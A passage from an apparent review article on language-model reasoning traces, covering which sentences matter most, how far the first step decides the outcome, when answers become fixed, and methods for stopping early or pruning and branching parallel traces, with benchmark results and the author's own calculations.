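2. They sampled 100 rollouts from just before S, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place.
3. They kept only the rollouts from step 2 in which the new sentence differed in meaning from S, according to an embedding model.
4. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ that is zero when they are the same.

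The third step distinguishes this measure from advantage. Suppose a model writes the same plan nine times out of ten. It succeeds 80% of the time with that plan and 30% of the time with any other. The value before the plan is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, so the plan's advantage is only 0.05. Counterfactual importance compares the 80% with the 30%, which shows how much the choice of plan matters even if the model rarely chooses differently.

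Sentences that set out a plan or managed uncertainty, for instance by doubting an earlier step or backtracking, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. This is probably because a calculation usually follows from an earlier decision. Once a model has decided to convert a number to decimal, it will do much the same multiplications in any rollout. Forcing an immediate answer after each sentence gives the opposite ranking, with calculations at the top, because the forced answer can change only once the model has done the calculation.

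In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, four for each of the five digits, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Its expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it proposed converting the number to decimal instead. When the researchers resampled sentence 13, one alternative began by writing the first digit as 0110 and led to a wrong answer, while another also proposed converting to decimal and led to the right one.

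The model began this trace with the wrong plan and succeeded because it changed course. The decisive sentence came early, but a method that judged the trace by its first 10 sentences might still have discarded it.

Noise probably doesn't explain why plans rank above calculations. The estimates are least reliable when few of the new sentences differ in meaning, which is more common for calculations. Noise tends to make two distributions look further apart, so it would make calculations seem more important.

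An effect of position is harder to rule out. Sentences that set up the problem are fairly important and come about 10% of the way through on average, while self-checks are less important and mostly come in the second half. Comparing sentences of the same type at different positions would help separate the effect of position from that of type. Bogdan and colleagues found the same ranking of sentence types in an 8B distilled Llama model, but they used the same 10 problems. Resampling once may also understate the importance of a plan that the model would reintroduce later, which is why Macar and colleagues went on to measure resilience.

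Another method, which takes less compute, ranks sentences by how much attention they receive from later ones. Planning and uncertainty sentences again scored highly, as did self-checks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied this method to a 7B distilled DeepSeek model and also found many planning and self-reflective sentences among the most influential. But attention is only a rough guide to influence. In the 14B model, the correlation between a sentence's attention score and its effect on later sentences under resampling averaged just 0.22.

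### A first step from a larger model

If early decisions are a weak point for small models, help with the first one should raise their accuracy. In *First-Step Advantage*, Jain, Miller and colleagues (2025) had a larger model write the first step of GSM8K solutions, with at most one equation, and let a smaller model finish. Solutions in GSM8K take two to eight steps. When GPT-4 wrote the first step, OLMo-7B's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 37.9%, Gemma-7B's from 46.6% to 63.5%, and Mistral-7B's from 40.3% to 49.5%.

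The result of the first step differed from the final answer in 999 of 1,000 problems checked, so the larger model wasn't simply supplying the final answer. But it did part of each solution, and doing any other step might have helped as much.

As a rough estimate, suppose every problem takes four equally hard steps and the model has to get all of them right. Mistral-7B's accuracy of 40.3% would then mean that it gets each step right about 80% of the time, and doing any one step for it would raise its accuracy to about 51%. It actually reached 49.5%, so its gain could come entirely from having one step fewer to do. The same calculation predicts 22% for OLMo-7B and 56% for Gemma-7B, well below their actual results. For those two models, the first step seems to matter more than an average step.

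The quality of the first step also matters. Phi-3-mini scored 77.0% alone and 80.3% with a first step from GPT-4, but 75.1% with one from LLaMA2-70B, which is larger than Phi-3-mini but weaker at these problems. A model used to write the first step therefore needs to be better at the task than the model that finishes the solution.

Jain and colleagues also tried to improve the first step without outside help. Their method, QuestCoT, uses examples in the prompt to teach the model to begin its reasoning with a question about how to start. On one problem, a model without this prompt treated half a dozen plates as half a plate. With the prompt, it first wrote a question about how many cups were in 20 dozen, then went on to count the plates correctly. Across seven models and four sets of word problems, QuestCoT raised accuracy in 26 of 28 cases. OLMo-7B gained 5.8 points on GSM8K, but LLaMA3-8B,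 which already scored 78.9%, gained only about one point.

Asking one question at the start also worked better than asking one before every step, and it used fewer tokens. The researchers read more than 100 solutions and found that the extra questions created more chances for errors to spread. This is some of the best evidence for concentrating effort on the beginning. But the models had at most 8 billion parameters and wrote short solutions to simple problems, so the result may not hold for models that reason for thousands of words.

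### Training a model to start better

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, tried to train models to begin their responses better. They first took the opening 15% of correct and incorrect responses by distilled DeepSeek models and had the same models continue from there. Accuracy fell by up to 27.5 points when the opening came from an incorrect response and rose by up to 20.2 points when it came from a correct one. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad opening recovered at most 9.2 points. They call this influence of the opening the Beginning Lock-in Effect.

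"Lock-in" is a strong term for these results. Even if the largest fall and the largest rise came from the same model and benchmark, the gap between good and bad openings would be 47.7 points. By the earlier formula for continuing from successful and failed attempts, the first 15% of the trace would then determine at most about 48% of the outcome, which is a large share for a short opening but leaves more than half to the rest of the trace.

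Their training method uses reinforcement learning but updates the model only on the opening tokens of each response. It combines two strategies:

- *Progressive Prefix Retention*: training starts with the first 15% of each response. Each time accuracy on a validation set stops improving, the share rises by 5 percentage points, up to 35%.
- *Continuation Accumulated Reward*: the model writes eight continuations from each opening, and the reward is the number of correct answers among these and the original response. This gives a better estimate of the opening's value than a single result, which depends heavily on luck.

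The method raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks from 57.0% to 69.3%. DAPO reached 64.4%, both when training on all tokens and when training only on the 20% where the model was most uncertain. The gains were similar for the 1.7B and 8B models.

Training seems to have improved the openings themselves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained little when it continued from the untrained Qwen3-4B's openings, and did worse on AIME 2025. Continuing from the trained model's openings raised its accuracy by up to 9 points. The trained models also wrote shorter responses, so their openings could contain more of the solution, and some of the gain may come from that rather than from better choices.

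Much of the gain from training on the beginning of the trace came from judging the openings more accurately. When Sun and colleagues judged each opening by a single sample, Qwen3-4B averaged 60.5%, worse than when it was trained on all tokens or on the most uncertain ones. Accuracy rose to 66.1% with four continuations per opening and 69.4% with eight. Sampling several continuations might also have improved training on uncertain tokens later in the trace, but Sun and colleagues did not test that.

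## When the answer becomes fixed, and what stopping there saves

A better opening raises a model's chance of success, but it doesn't show how long the model needs to keep reasoning. In long traces, the answer often settles near the middle or earlier, and stopping there would free the remaining tokens for other attempts or questions. But that point is much harder to recognize while the model is still writing than afterward, and most methods that try to stop there lose some accuracy.

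### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Scalena and colleagues let a model write a full trace and then cut it after each sentence. At each cut they add the marker that ends the reasoning section and the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and the model completes the answer. A trace of 50 sentences gives 51 forced answers, including one with no reasoning at all. The probability of the answer's first token serves as the model's confidence, p_i, after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

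i* = argmax (p_i − p_(i−1))

Every trace has a largest rise in confidence, even if its answer settles gradually. The evidence that answers settle abruptly is that, over 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In all the models tested, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its level without reasoning and its level after the full trace.

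An abrupt jump is not surprising in mathematics, because a model that is almost certain to succeed may still give a wrong answer if forced to answer before the last calculation. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) uses "commitment" for the chance that an answer forced now would be right, as distinct from the value of the prefix. Unlike the value, commitment can rise or fall on average as the model continues. The boundary shows when the answer becomes available, which may be long after success became likely.

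### Where the boundary falls

Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on MATH500, AIME 2025, logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA-Diamond). On average, the answer became fixed around the middle of the trace. The Gemma model often settled after only 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

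Scalena and colleagues excluded traces in which the model was already right without reasoning from these figures, so across all traces the answer would become fixed earlier on average. They also excluded traces in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes most failures, so we can infer little from these figures about when wrong answers become fixed. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) measured this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option was already ahead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead at every later check.

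*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) avoids the selection by forcing an answer every 2,048 tokens in all 3,551 traces that Qwen3.5-9B wrote on two sets of questions. An answer counts as fixed from the first point after which every forced answer matches the final one. Half of the traces reached that point within the first 36% of their reasoning. Tokens after that point made up 54% of all reasoning tokens on the harder set and 64% on the easier set.

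Scalena and colleagues conclude that the boundary's position depends more on the model family than on difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a strong effect of difficulty in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, forced answers matched the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, their accuracy started near chance and improved gradually. The results may disagree because Scalena and colleagues dropped traces that were right without reasoning, which removed many of the easy questions on which answers settle at once.

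Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, also found that the task mattered more than the model. They compared when the answer became readable in a model's activations with when it appeared in the text. How closely the two matched varied widely across seven benchmarks, but they detected no significant difference between their four main models.

### What a late boundary says about the first step

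A boundary near the middle suggests that the first step does not fix the answer. If it did, answers forced from then on would match the final one. Models often produce a confident answer before the boundary and later change it. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH500 traces, these temporary answers had an average probability of 0.69. Traces with at least one of them averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer.

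The model tends to make the same temporary guesses each time it attempts a problem. For pairs of traces on one MATH500 problem, the median overlap was 0.71 (the number of guesses found in both traces, divided by the number found in either). The overlap would probably be lower if each opening led to different guesses, although the openings themselves may also be similar.

The opening could still steer the outcome without fixing it, since a good plan can make success likely long before the boundary. Whether the answer becomes fixed within the first step also depends on how long a first step is. In a 6,000-token trace, a boundary at 13% to 23% would fall after 780 to 1,380 tokens, and the faulty first steps that Liao and colleagues collected averaged 1,355 tokens. By their definition, the Gemma model's answer might sometimes become fixed within the first step.

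### Damage before and after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues also tested the boundary by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces, changing each chosen number by at most 5. In one condition, they cut off everything after the boundary and corrupted 20% of the numbers before it. The model still gave its original answer 61% of the time. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and the model gave its original answer 95% of the time. When they corrupted half of the numbers instead, the rates were 27% and 72%.

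The comparison is uneven because damage after the boundary leaves the beginning intact, and the beginning is enough by itself to produce the answer. When the damage comes before the boundary, there is no later text to restate or correct the numbers. The damage may also change a stated answer that the model then copies. Keeping the later text in both conditions would be fairer.

The later reasoning still seems to influence the answer, since heavily corrupting the text after the boundary left only 72% of answers unchanged. The original text after the boundary doesn't change the answer because it agrees with it, but text that contradicts the answer can still change it.

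### The "reasoning horizon" in short chains

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, place the end of useful reasoning much later, at roughly 70% to 100% of the chain. They tested three instruction-following models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, a bracket-matching task and synthetic logic problems. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They define the reasoning horizon as the step with the largest fall, not counting the first step.

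The horizon came at step 5 or 6 on GSM8K, between steps 9 and 11 of 12 in bracket matching, and between steps 11 and 16 of 16 in the logic problems. Ye and colleagues conclude that later steps contribute little and that a system could cut them. But the horizon is where the effect peaks, and steps after the peak can still have an effect. For two of the three models, the peak on the logic problems was the last step, so there were no later steps to cut. For the third, Gemma-2-9B, corrupting the logic steps made the model prefer the correct answer more strongly on average, so its horizon is unlikely to mark where the reasoning was most useful.

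Several differences could explain why this estimate is so much later than the commitment boundary:

- *Method*: Scalena and colleagues look for the largest gain from unaltered text, while Ye and colleagues look for the largest loss from a wrong step. A wrong step late in the chain comes right before the answer, where the model is most likely to copy it. An early step may also show little effect because the steps before it were already sufficient, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.
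- *Task*: in bracket matching, every step updates a record of which brackets are open, so the model needs the last update as much as the others.
- *Length*: short chains usually end soon after the answer appears, while reasoning models go on to check it. If a solution takes 10 steps, two closing steps put its end at 83% of the chain, and 12 steps of checking would put it at 45%.

The two results may therefore describe the same event, the end of the derivation, in traces with different amounts of text after it.

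### Checking an answer already written

Reasoning models do a lot of checking after they first state an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find each possible answer stated in the traces of eight reasoning models, and calls everything after the first one reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one.

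The table shows how much of the trace came before the first answer, calculated from their token counts, and the accuracy of the first and final answers in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024, tokens before first answer | AIME 2024, first → final | MATH500, tokens before first answer | MATH500, first → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87% | 53.3 → 52.1 | 75% | 85.2 → 90.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86% | 76.4 → 78.5 | 73% | 90.9 → 93.9 |
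| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 81.7 → 82.1 | 52% | 92.2 → 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 73% | 89.6 → 90.0 | 51% | 95.2 → 98.4 |

On AIME problems, the first answer comes late, so stopping there saves less. On the easier MATH500 problems, the models generate up to half of their tokens after writing an answer.

The small share of corrections understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers are already right. Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong on 7.8% of MATH500 problems. Its final accuracy was 5.2 points higher than its first-answer accuracy, so reflection must have corrected at least two thirds of those errors. By the same calculation, it corrected at least 28% of the wrong first answers on Olympiad Bench, which is harder. On AIME 2024, the net gain was only 2% of the wrong first answers. Some of these corrections may not be real, since human checkers rejected about 6% of the extracted answers.

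### What stopping saves

To stop once the answer is fixed, a system has to recognize that point without seeing the rest of the trace. Scalena and colleagues trained probes on MATH500 traces to tell from a model's activations whether it had no guess, a temporary guess or its final one. Stopping after two "final" predictions in a row would save a median of 35% of the reasoning tokens for gpt-oss-20b on MATH500, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 55% for Gemma. On the other benchmarks, the savings ranged from 6% to 55%.

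The loss in accuracy depends on how cautious the stopping rule is. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH500, stopping at the first "final" prediction saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy, a loss of about 9 points. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% and lost about 2 points. On ZebraLogic, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%, which is a bad trade. The probes still did better than cutting every trace at the same percentage of its length.

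Boppana and colleagues used similar probes on larger models and saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained one small model to spot the first written answer in Qwen3-8B's traces and another to predict which questions needed more reflection. Using both saved 24.5% of the tokens across five mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy fell by 2.9 points. On MATH500 they saved 37.6% and accuracy fell by 1.4 points, while on the harder AIME 2025 they saved 21.7% and accuracy fell by 5.0 points.

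*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared published stopping methods by replaying the same traces through all of them. On mathematics and science questions, every method except a very cautious one reduced accuracy in all five models tested. For Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 82.1% with full reasoning, the other methods lost between 4 and 30 points. On programming problems, they lost between 8 and 19 points from a full-reasoning score of 53.0%. A program takes hundreds of tokens to write, so a short forced answer is a much weaker sign of whether the model is ready to answer.

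Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the results of an ideal rule that chooses, for each question, the smallest reasoning budget that gives a correct answer. The rule raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy to 89.1% and used fewer tokens. This figure is too optimistic, because the rule checks several answers against the answer key and keeps any that happen to be right. But part of the gain may be real. When the researchers sampled eight answers at each of many random stopping points, accuracy sometimes fell later in a trace by more than sampling noise would explain, so further reasoning evidently turns some models' correct answers into wrong ones.

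Forcing a stop also doesn't always end the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found that models sometimes kept deriving or checking results in the answer section, so counting only the tokens removed from the reasoning section would overstate the savings.

### When a vote settles

When a system samples many traces and votes, it can track the vote instead of each trace. In *Parallel-Probe*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 traces per question from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and forced an answer every 500 tokens. On average, the eventual winning answer first took the lead 31% of the way through the longest trace.

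That is later than it sounds, because the longest trace in a large sample is unusually long. In votes over 64 traces from Qwen3-8B on competition problems, the longest trace averaged about 31,900 tokens and the mean was about 17,200. A point at 0.31 of the longest trace would be 9,900 tokens, or 57% of the mean. The winning answer may also lose the lead after first taking it.

Parallel-Probe stops all traces once the majority answer has stayed the same for several checks. It also drops individual traces that keep disagreeing with the majority. For Qwen3-8B, this used 25% fewer tokens than the full vote, and average accuracy on three competitions was 68.5%, compared with 68.6%. The 1.7B model lost about 2 points. When each Qwen3-8B trace stopped on its own as soon as its answer seemed stable, accuracy fell to 63.2% and token use fell by only 19%. A majority is less likely than a single trace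 to settle temporarily on a wrong answer.

The majority answer among traces is still unreliable early on. Parallel-Probe waits until after a warm-up period to stop or drop any traces, and removing that period lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy on two AIME sets from 25.8% to 23.5%.

A system that doesn't need its answer quickly can save far more tokens by sampling traces one at a time and stopping when enough of them agree. In the same comparison, this older method used 64% fewer tokens than the full vote for Qwen3-8B and scored the same 68.6%. But the traces don't run in parallel, so it generates about 12 times as many tokens in sequence. Most of the wasted tokens in a vote over 64 traces seem to come from sampling more traces than needed, rather than from the last few thousand tokens of each trace.

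### When to stop

Stopping after step t lowers accuracy by V_t − π_t, where V_t is the value of the prefix and π_t is the commitment. Stopping is worthwhile when using the saved tokens elsewhere would raise accuracy by more than this.

Suppose a model forced to answer now would be right 80% of the time, and 5,000 more tokens of reasoning would raise that to 82%. Sampling more traces can take far more tokens for a similar gain. In one of Lorup's tests, majority voting over four traces raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.5% with a single trace to 88.3%, but used about 48,000 extra tokens per question. On questions like those, the model should finish its trace before the system samples another. Stopping sooner makes more sense where extra samples raise accuracy more.

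In practice, neither probability is available to a system, and a wrong answer that the model will later correct can look just as stable as a right one. Lorup estimates that stopping each trace exactly where its answer became fixed would keep every answer and use only 35% to 44% of Qwen3.5-9B's tokens, but that point can be identified only in hindsight. Stopping once three forced answers in a row agreed, meaning the answer had not changed over 4,096 tokens, lowered the model's score by 2.4 to 9.2 points.

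Training can remove much of the excess with less loss of accuracy. Lorup fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B mainly on its own shortest correct traces. On 8,983 test questions, the fine-tuned model used 34% fewer tokens and scored 82.0%, compared with 82.2% for the original. Of the reasoning tokens saved, 86% came from the part after the answer was fixed. But both models had a limit of 32,000 reasoning tokens, which cut off the original more often. When Lorup let the unfinished traces continue to 80,000 tokens, the fine-tuned model solved 25 fewer than the original of the 1,276 hardest problems. Fifteen of those 25 were among 279 competition problems, where long reasoning helps most.

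A system can also use forced answers to decide whether to sample a second trace. In another of Lorup's tests, the fine-tuned model finished each trace, and the system sampled a second one only if the final answer disagreed with either of the last two forced answers. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of that of a system that always started with two traces, and it used a third fewer tokens.

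## Sampling many beginnings and continuing the best

Early pruning abandons attempts whose beginnings score badly, which saves the tokens needed to finish them. This can remove more than 70% of the tokens in a vote over many traces without lowering accuracy. But most of that saving comes from finishing fewer traces, so the scoring is useful only if the chosen traces do better than the same number of traces sampled without it.

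### How early pruning works

Liao and colleagues propose early pruning because of the correlation they found between the first step and the final answer. For each question, the method has four stages:

1. The model writes 64 beginnings of 512 tokens each.
2. A process reward model with 7 billion parameters scores each beginning.
3. The model finishes the 16 beginnings with the highest scores, and the system discards the other 48.
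4. The 16 finished traces vote on the answer.

Let N be the number of beginnings, M the number finished, l the length of a beginning and L the average length of a full trace. The number of generated tokens is then

M·L + (N − M)·l

On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's traces average just under 12,000 tokens. The 16 finished traces take about 191,500 tokens and the 48 discarded beginnings about 24,600, for a total of 216,000, compared with 766,000 for a vote over 64 full traces.

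The formula leaves out the reward model, which reads about 33,000 tokens. Reading is much faster than writing because a model can process a whole text at once, but the two take a similar amount of arithmetic per token.

The table shows accuracy in percent, with the full vote over 64 traces to the left of each arrow and early pruning to the right. The last column shows the number of tokens early pruning used as a share of the number the full vote used.

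| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT | GPQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 60.0 → 60.0 | 40.0 → 40.0 | 23.3 → 26.7 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 86.7 → 86.7 | 73.3 → 73.3 | 56.7 → 56.7 | 64.1 → 63.6 | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 → 83.3 | 70.0 → 70.0 | 56.7 → 60.0 | 61.1 → 62.1 | 28% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 80.0 → 80.0 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 40.0 → 40.0 | 50.5 → 52.5 | 29% |

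Each of the three competition sets has 30 problems, so both changes on HMMT (the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament) amount to a single problem. Early pruning keeps the accuracy of the full vote.

Liao and colleagues also tested variations of the method on the 32B model. Beginnings of 256 tokens gave lower accuracy, probably because they contain too little reasoning for the reward model to judge. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters made little difference, whether it was trained to score steps or whole answers.

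### The missing comparison

A vote over 16 traces that nobody has scored would cost 191,500 tokens, or 25% of the full vote. Early pruning costs 28%. The scoring therefore saves nothing by itself and makes a 16-trace vote about 13% more expensive. For the same number of tokens as early pruning, a system could finish

M + (N − M)·l/L

ordinary traces, which is about 18 in this case. Early pruning is worth using only if 16 selected traces vote better than 18 unselected ones.

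Liao and colleagues plot voting accuracy for different numbers of traces, but their results table has no row for 16 unselected traces, and in the text they compare against all 64. They could add the missing comparison without generating new traces by repeatedly drawing 16 at random from the 64 complete traces they already have for each question and averaging the results.

Plain voting may lose little accuracy when it uses 16 traces instead of 64. In *OPE*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 traces per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on HMMT 2025. Voting accuracy stopped rising after about 20 traces, although the chance that at least one trace was right kept growing. If Liao and colleagues' models behave similarly, 16 unselected traces would come close to the accuracy of the full vote, so matching it with 16 traces selected by score would not be evidence that the scores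 help.

There are some hints that scoring the beginnings helps. Wen and colleagues report that a plain vote over 16 traces from the 1.5B DeepSeek model scored 47.8% on AIME 2024, while Liao and colleagues' early pruning reached 60.0% with the same model and the same number of finished traces. But Wen and colleagues limited each trace to about 16,000 tokens, half of Liao and colleagues' limit, and sampled at a lower temperature, so the 12-point gap may have little to do with scoring.

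The result with 256-token beginnings is another hint that the scores aren't random. If they were, the length of the beginnings wouldn't affect which traces are chosen, and accuracy should stay the same. However, that test covers only 90 problems, and much larger reward models made no difference, as one would expect if scoring contributed little.

*Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) tests more cleanly whether scores improve a vote. Its method, STEP, uses a small network that reads the model's internal activations at the end of each step and estimates whether the trace will succeed. The researchers compared an ordinary vote over 64 traces with a vote over the same traces that gave more weight to those with higher scores. Across two models and three benchmarks, weighting raised accuracy by 1.1 to 6.7 points.

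The same comparison included the 7B reward model that Liao and colleagues use. STEP's scores beat it by at most 4.2 points on any benchmark, so where STEP gained 6.7 points over a plain vote, the reward model gained at least 2.5. Both kinds of score therefore contain information that a plain vote misses. But both methods scored complete traces in this test, and judging a trace from its first 512 tokens is much harder.

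### How good the scores have to be

In the earlier example, the model picks plan A 40% of the time and plan B otherwise. Plan A succeeds 90% of the time and plan B 20%, so the overall success rate is 48%. Suppose a system samples two beginnings, each long enough to reveal the plan, and finishes one of them.

- Both beginnings use plan A with probability 0.16 and plan B with probability 0.36. They differ with probability 0.48.
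- If the scorer prefers plan A in 70% of the mixed pairs, the system finishes plan A with probability 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.7 = 0.496.
- The success rate is then 0.496 × 0.9 + 0.504 × 0.2 = 0.55.

A scorer that picks at random chooses plan A in half of the mixed pairs. The system then finishes plan A with probability 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, the same as without any selection, so the success rate stays at 48%.

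With four beginnings and a perfect scorer, the system misses plan A only if all four use plan B, which happens 13% of the time. The success rate rises to 0.87 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.2 = 0.81. If a full trace has 12,000 tokens and a beginning has 512, the three discarded beginnings increase token use by 13%. That would be a very good use of tokens, but it depends on a perfect scorer. Adding more beginnings can't raise the success rate above 90%, because plan A fails 10% of the time.

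When several finished traces vote, scoring matters most on questions where a wrong answer is more common than the right one, because extra sampling can't help there. Suppose 30% of traces reach the right answer and 40% agree on the same wrong one, and the system keeps the quarter of traces with the highest scores. If the scores of right and wrong traces follow bell curves of equal width, the result depends on the AUROC within the question:

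- At 0.55, the right answer's share rises from 30% to about 35%. The main wrong answer falls to 37% and still wins.
- At 0.80, the right answer's share rises to about 63%, and it wins easily.

The predictors in He et al. averaged between 0.51 and 0.55 on attempts at the same question. Early pruning with scores of that quality would change the result only when the vote was already close.

Better scorers might use different information. In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues classify pruning methods by whether the signal comes from inside or outside the model and whether it is trained. A process reward model is an external, trained scorer, while a rule based on the model's own confidence is internal and needs no training. They argue that researchers have neglected trained internal signals, and propose one that uses a special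 token. STEP's scorer is also internal and trained. An internal scorer takes much less compute than a separate reward model because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

### When to judge a trace

Early scores are cheap because the system discards little text, but most of what will decide the outcome may not have happened yet. If scores and prefix values are roughly bell-shaped, keeping the best-scored of n beginnings raises the success rate by about

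ρ · √(s_t V_0(1 − V_0)) · c_n

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores and the true values of the prefixes, and s_t is the share of variance settled when the system judges them. The square root is the standard deviation of the prefix values. The factor c_n is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.91 for 22.

Suppose a model solves a problem 48% of the time, a full trace has 12,000 tokens, and the first 512 tokens settle 10% of the outcome. Choosing among four beginnings with a perfect scorer would raise the solve rate by about 16 percentage points and use 13% more tokens. If the system waited until 30% of the trace to choose, the beginnings might settle about a third of the outcome, as in Kim and colleagues' test of a 1.5B model. Choosing among four would then add about 30 points but use 90% more tokens.

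Using those extra tokens instead to choose among 22 beginnings of 512 tokens each would also add about 30 points. With perfect scores, choosing among many short beginnings would therefore work as well in this example as choosing among a few longer ones. The best time to judge depends on how much more accurate the scores become as the trace gets longer, and the accuracy of very early scores is doubtful. The first 512 tokens may do little more than restate the question and try a small case, and checking whether steps are valid gives a reward model no basis for ranking one correct restatement above another.

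Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) consider early scores too noisy to act on, so the search method in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* leaves each trace alone for its first 12,000 tokens. They also tried 8,000 and 16,000 on AIME 2025. They report that selecting too early can harm the reasoning and waiting too long wastes compute, though accuracy changed smoothly between the settings.

For the 8B model they tested, 12,000 tokens is about 45% of an average trace on AIME 2025. If Liao and colleagues' method waited that long to discard 48 of 64 traces and then finished the other 16, it would use about a million tokens, enough for 38 average traces.

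Late pruning also risks removing traces that have already answered. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) starts 32 traces and prunes those that show more signs of hesitation. On AIME and AMC problems (the AMC is an easier mathematics competition), an average of 14.7 traces had produced an answer before pruning began. The method counts these answers as votes and protects them from pruning, since how a trace would continue no longer matters once it has an answer. This protection made no difference when pruning was mild, but it saved correct answers on hard problems when pruning was aggressive.

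### Replacing weak traces with branches from strong ones

A system that waits thousands of tokens before judging prefixes can make better use of the good ones than by finishing each once. Yang and colleagues' method, Gambit, keeps 256 traces running. At regular intervals it ranks them by their average score so far, removes the 16 lowest and starts 16 new branches from the highest-scoring prefixes. Each branch reuses its parent's text and stored computation, so only its new tokens add to the token count. Gambit then chooses the answer by a score-weighted vote among the finished traces.

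A prefix can strongly affect whether the final answer is correct. On one hard AIME 2025 problem, for example, Yang and colleagues paused 64 traces midway, picked the one with the highest score and sampled 64 continuations from it. Of these, 87.5% were correct, compared with 6.2% of independent traces. On another hard problem, the rate rose from 1.6% to 39.1%.

The average value of a set of prefixes must equal the model's overall success rate. If that rate is 6.2%, at most about 7% of prefixes can have a value of 87.5%, so a random choice would probably have missed them. The scorer seems to have selected a rare good prefix, at least on this problem. But the prefix came from halfway through the trace, so it may already have contained most of the solution. The researchers also chose both problems as illustrations.

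The gains across whole benchmarks are much smaller. The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a plain vote over 256 traces, STEP (which removes low-scoring traces without replacing them), and Gambit, which uses the same scorer as STEP. The last column shows the average number of tokens per question across the five benchmarks, in millions.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA | Tokens |
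|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, plain vote | 86.7 | 86.7 | 50.8 | 65.0 | 68.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, STEP | 86.7 | 87.5 | 61.7 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gambit | 90.0 | 88.3 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek 8B, plain vote | 83.3 | 83.3 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 67.1 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek 8B, STEP | 83.3 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek 8B, Gambit | 85.8 | 85.0 | 65.6 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 3.5 |
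| Phi-4 14B, plain vote | 86.7 | 88.5 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 76.3 | 4.5 |
| Phi-4 14B, STEP | 87.5 | 90.0 | 56.7 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 2.5 |
| Phi-4 14B, Gambit | 88.3 | 90.0 | 58.3 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 1.7 |

Gambit beat the plain vote in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 3.5 points, and used 20% to 68% fewer tokens. STEP's average gain was 2.1 points, so replacing the removed traces with new branches added about 1.4 points on average. In three comparisons, it added nothing.

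Like Liao and colleagues, Yang and colleagues don't test a smaller plain vote with the same number of tokens. The omission matters less here because Gambit beats the larger vote instead of merely matching it. A smaller plain vote could match Gambit only if plain voting became more accurate with fewer traces. It is more plausible that some of the gain comes from weighting the votes by score, which by itself added up to 6.7 points in *Hidden States as Early Signals*.

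On GPQA, traces in a plain vote average about 8,900 to 11,900 tokens, depending on the model. Many would therefore finish before they were long enough for Gambit to branch from them, which may be why the gains on this benchmark are small.

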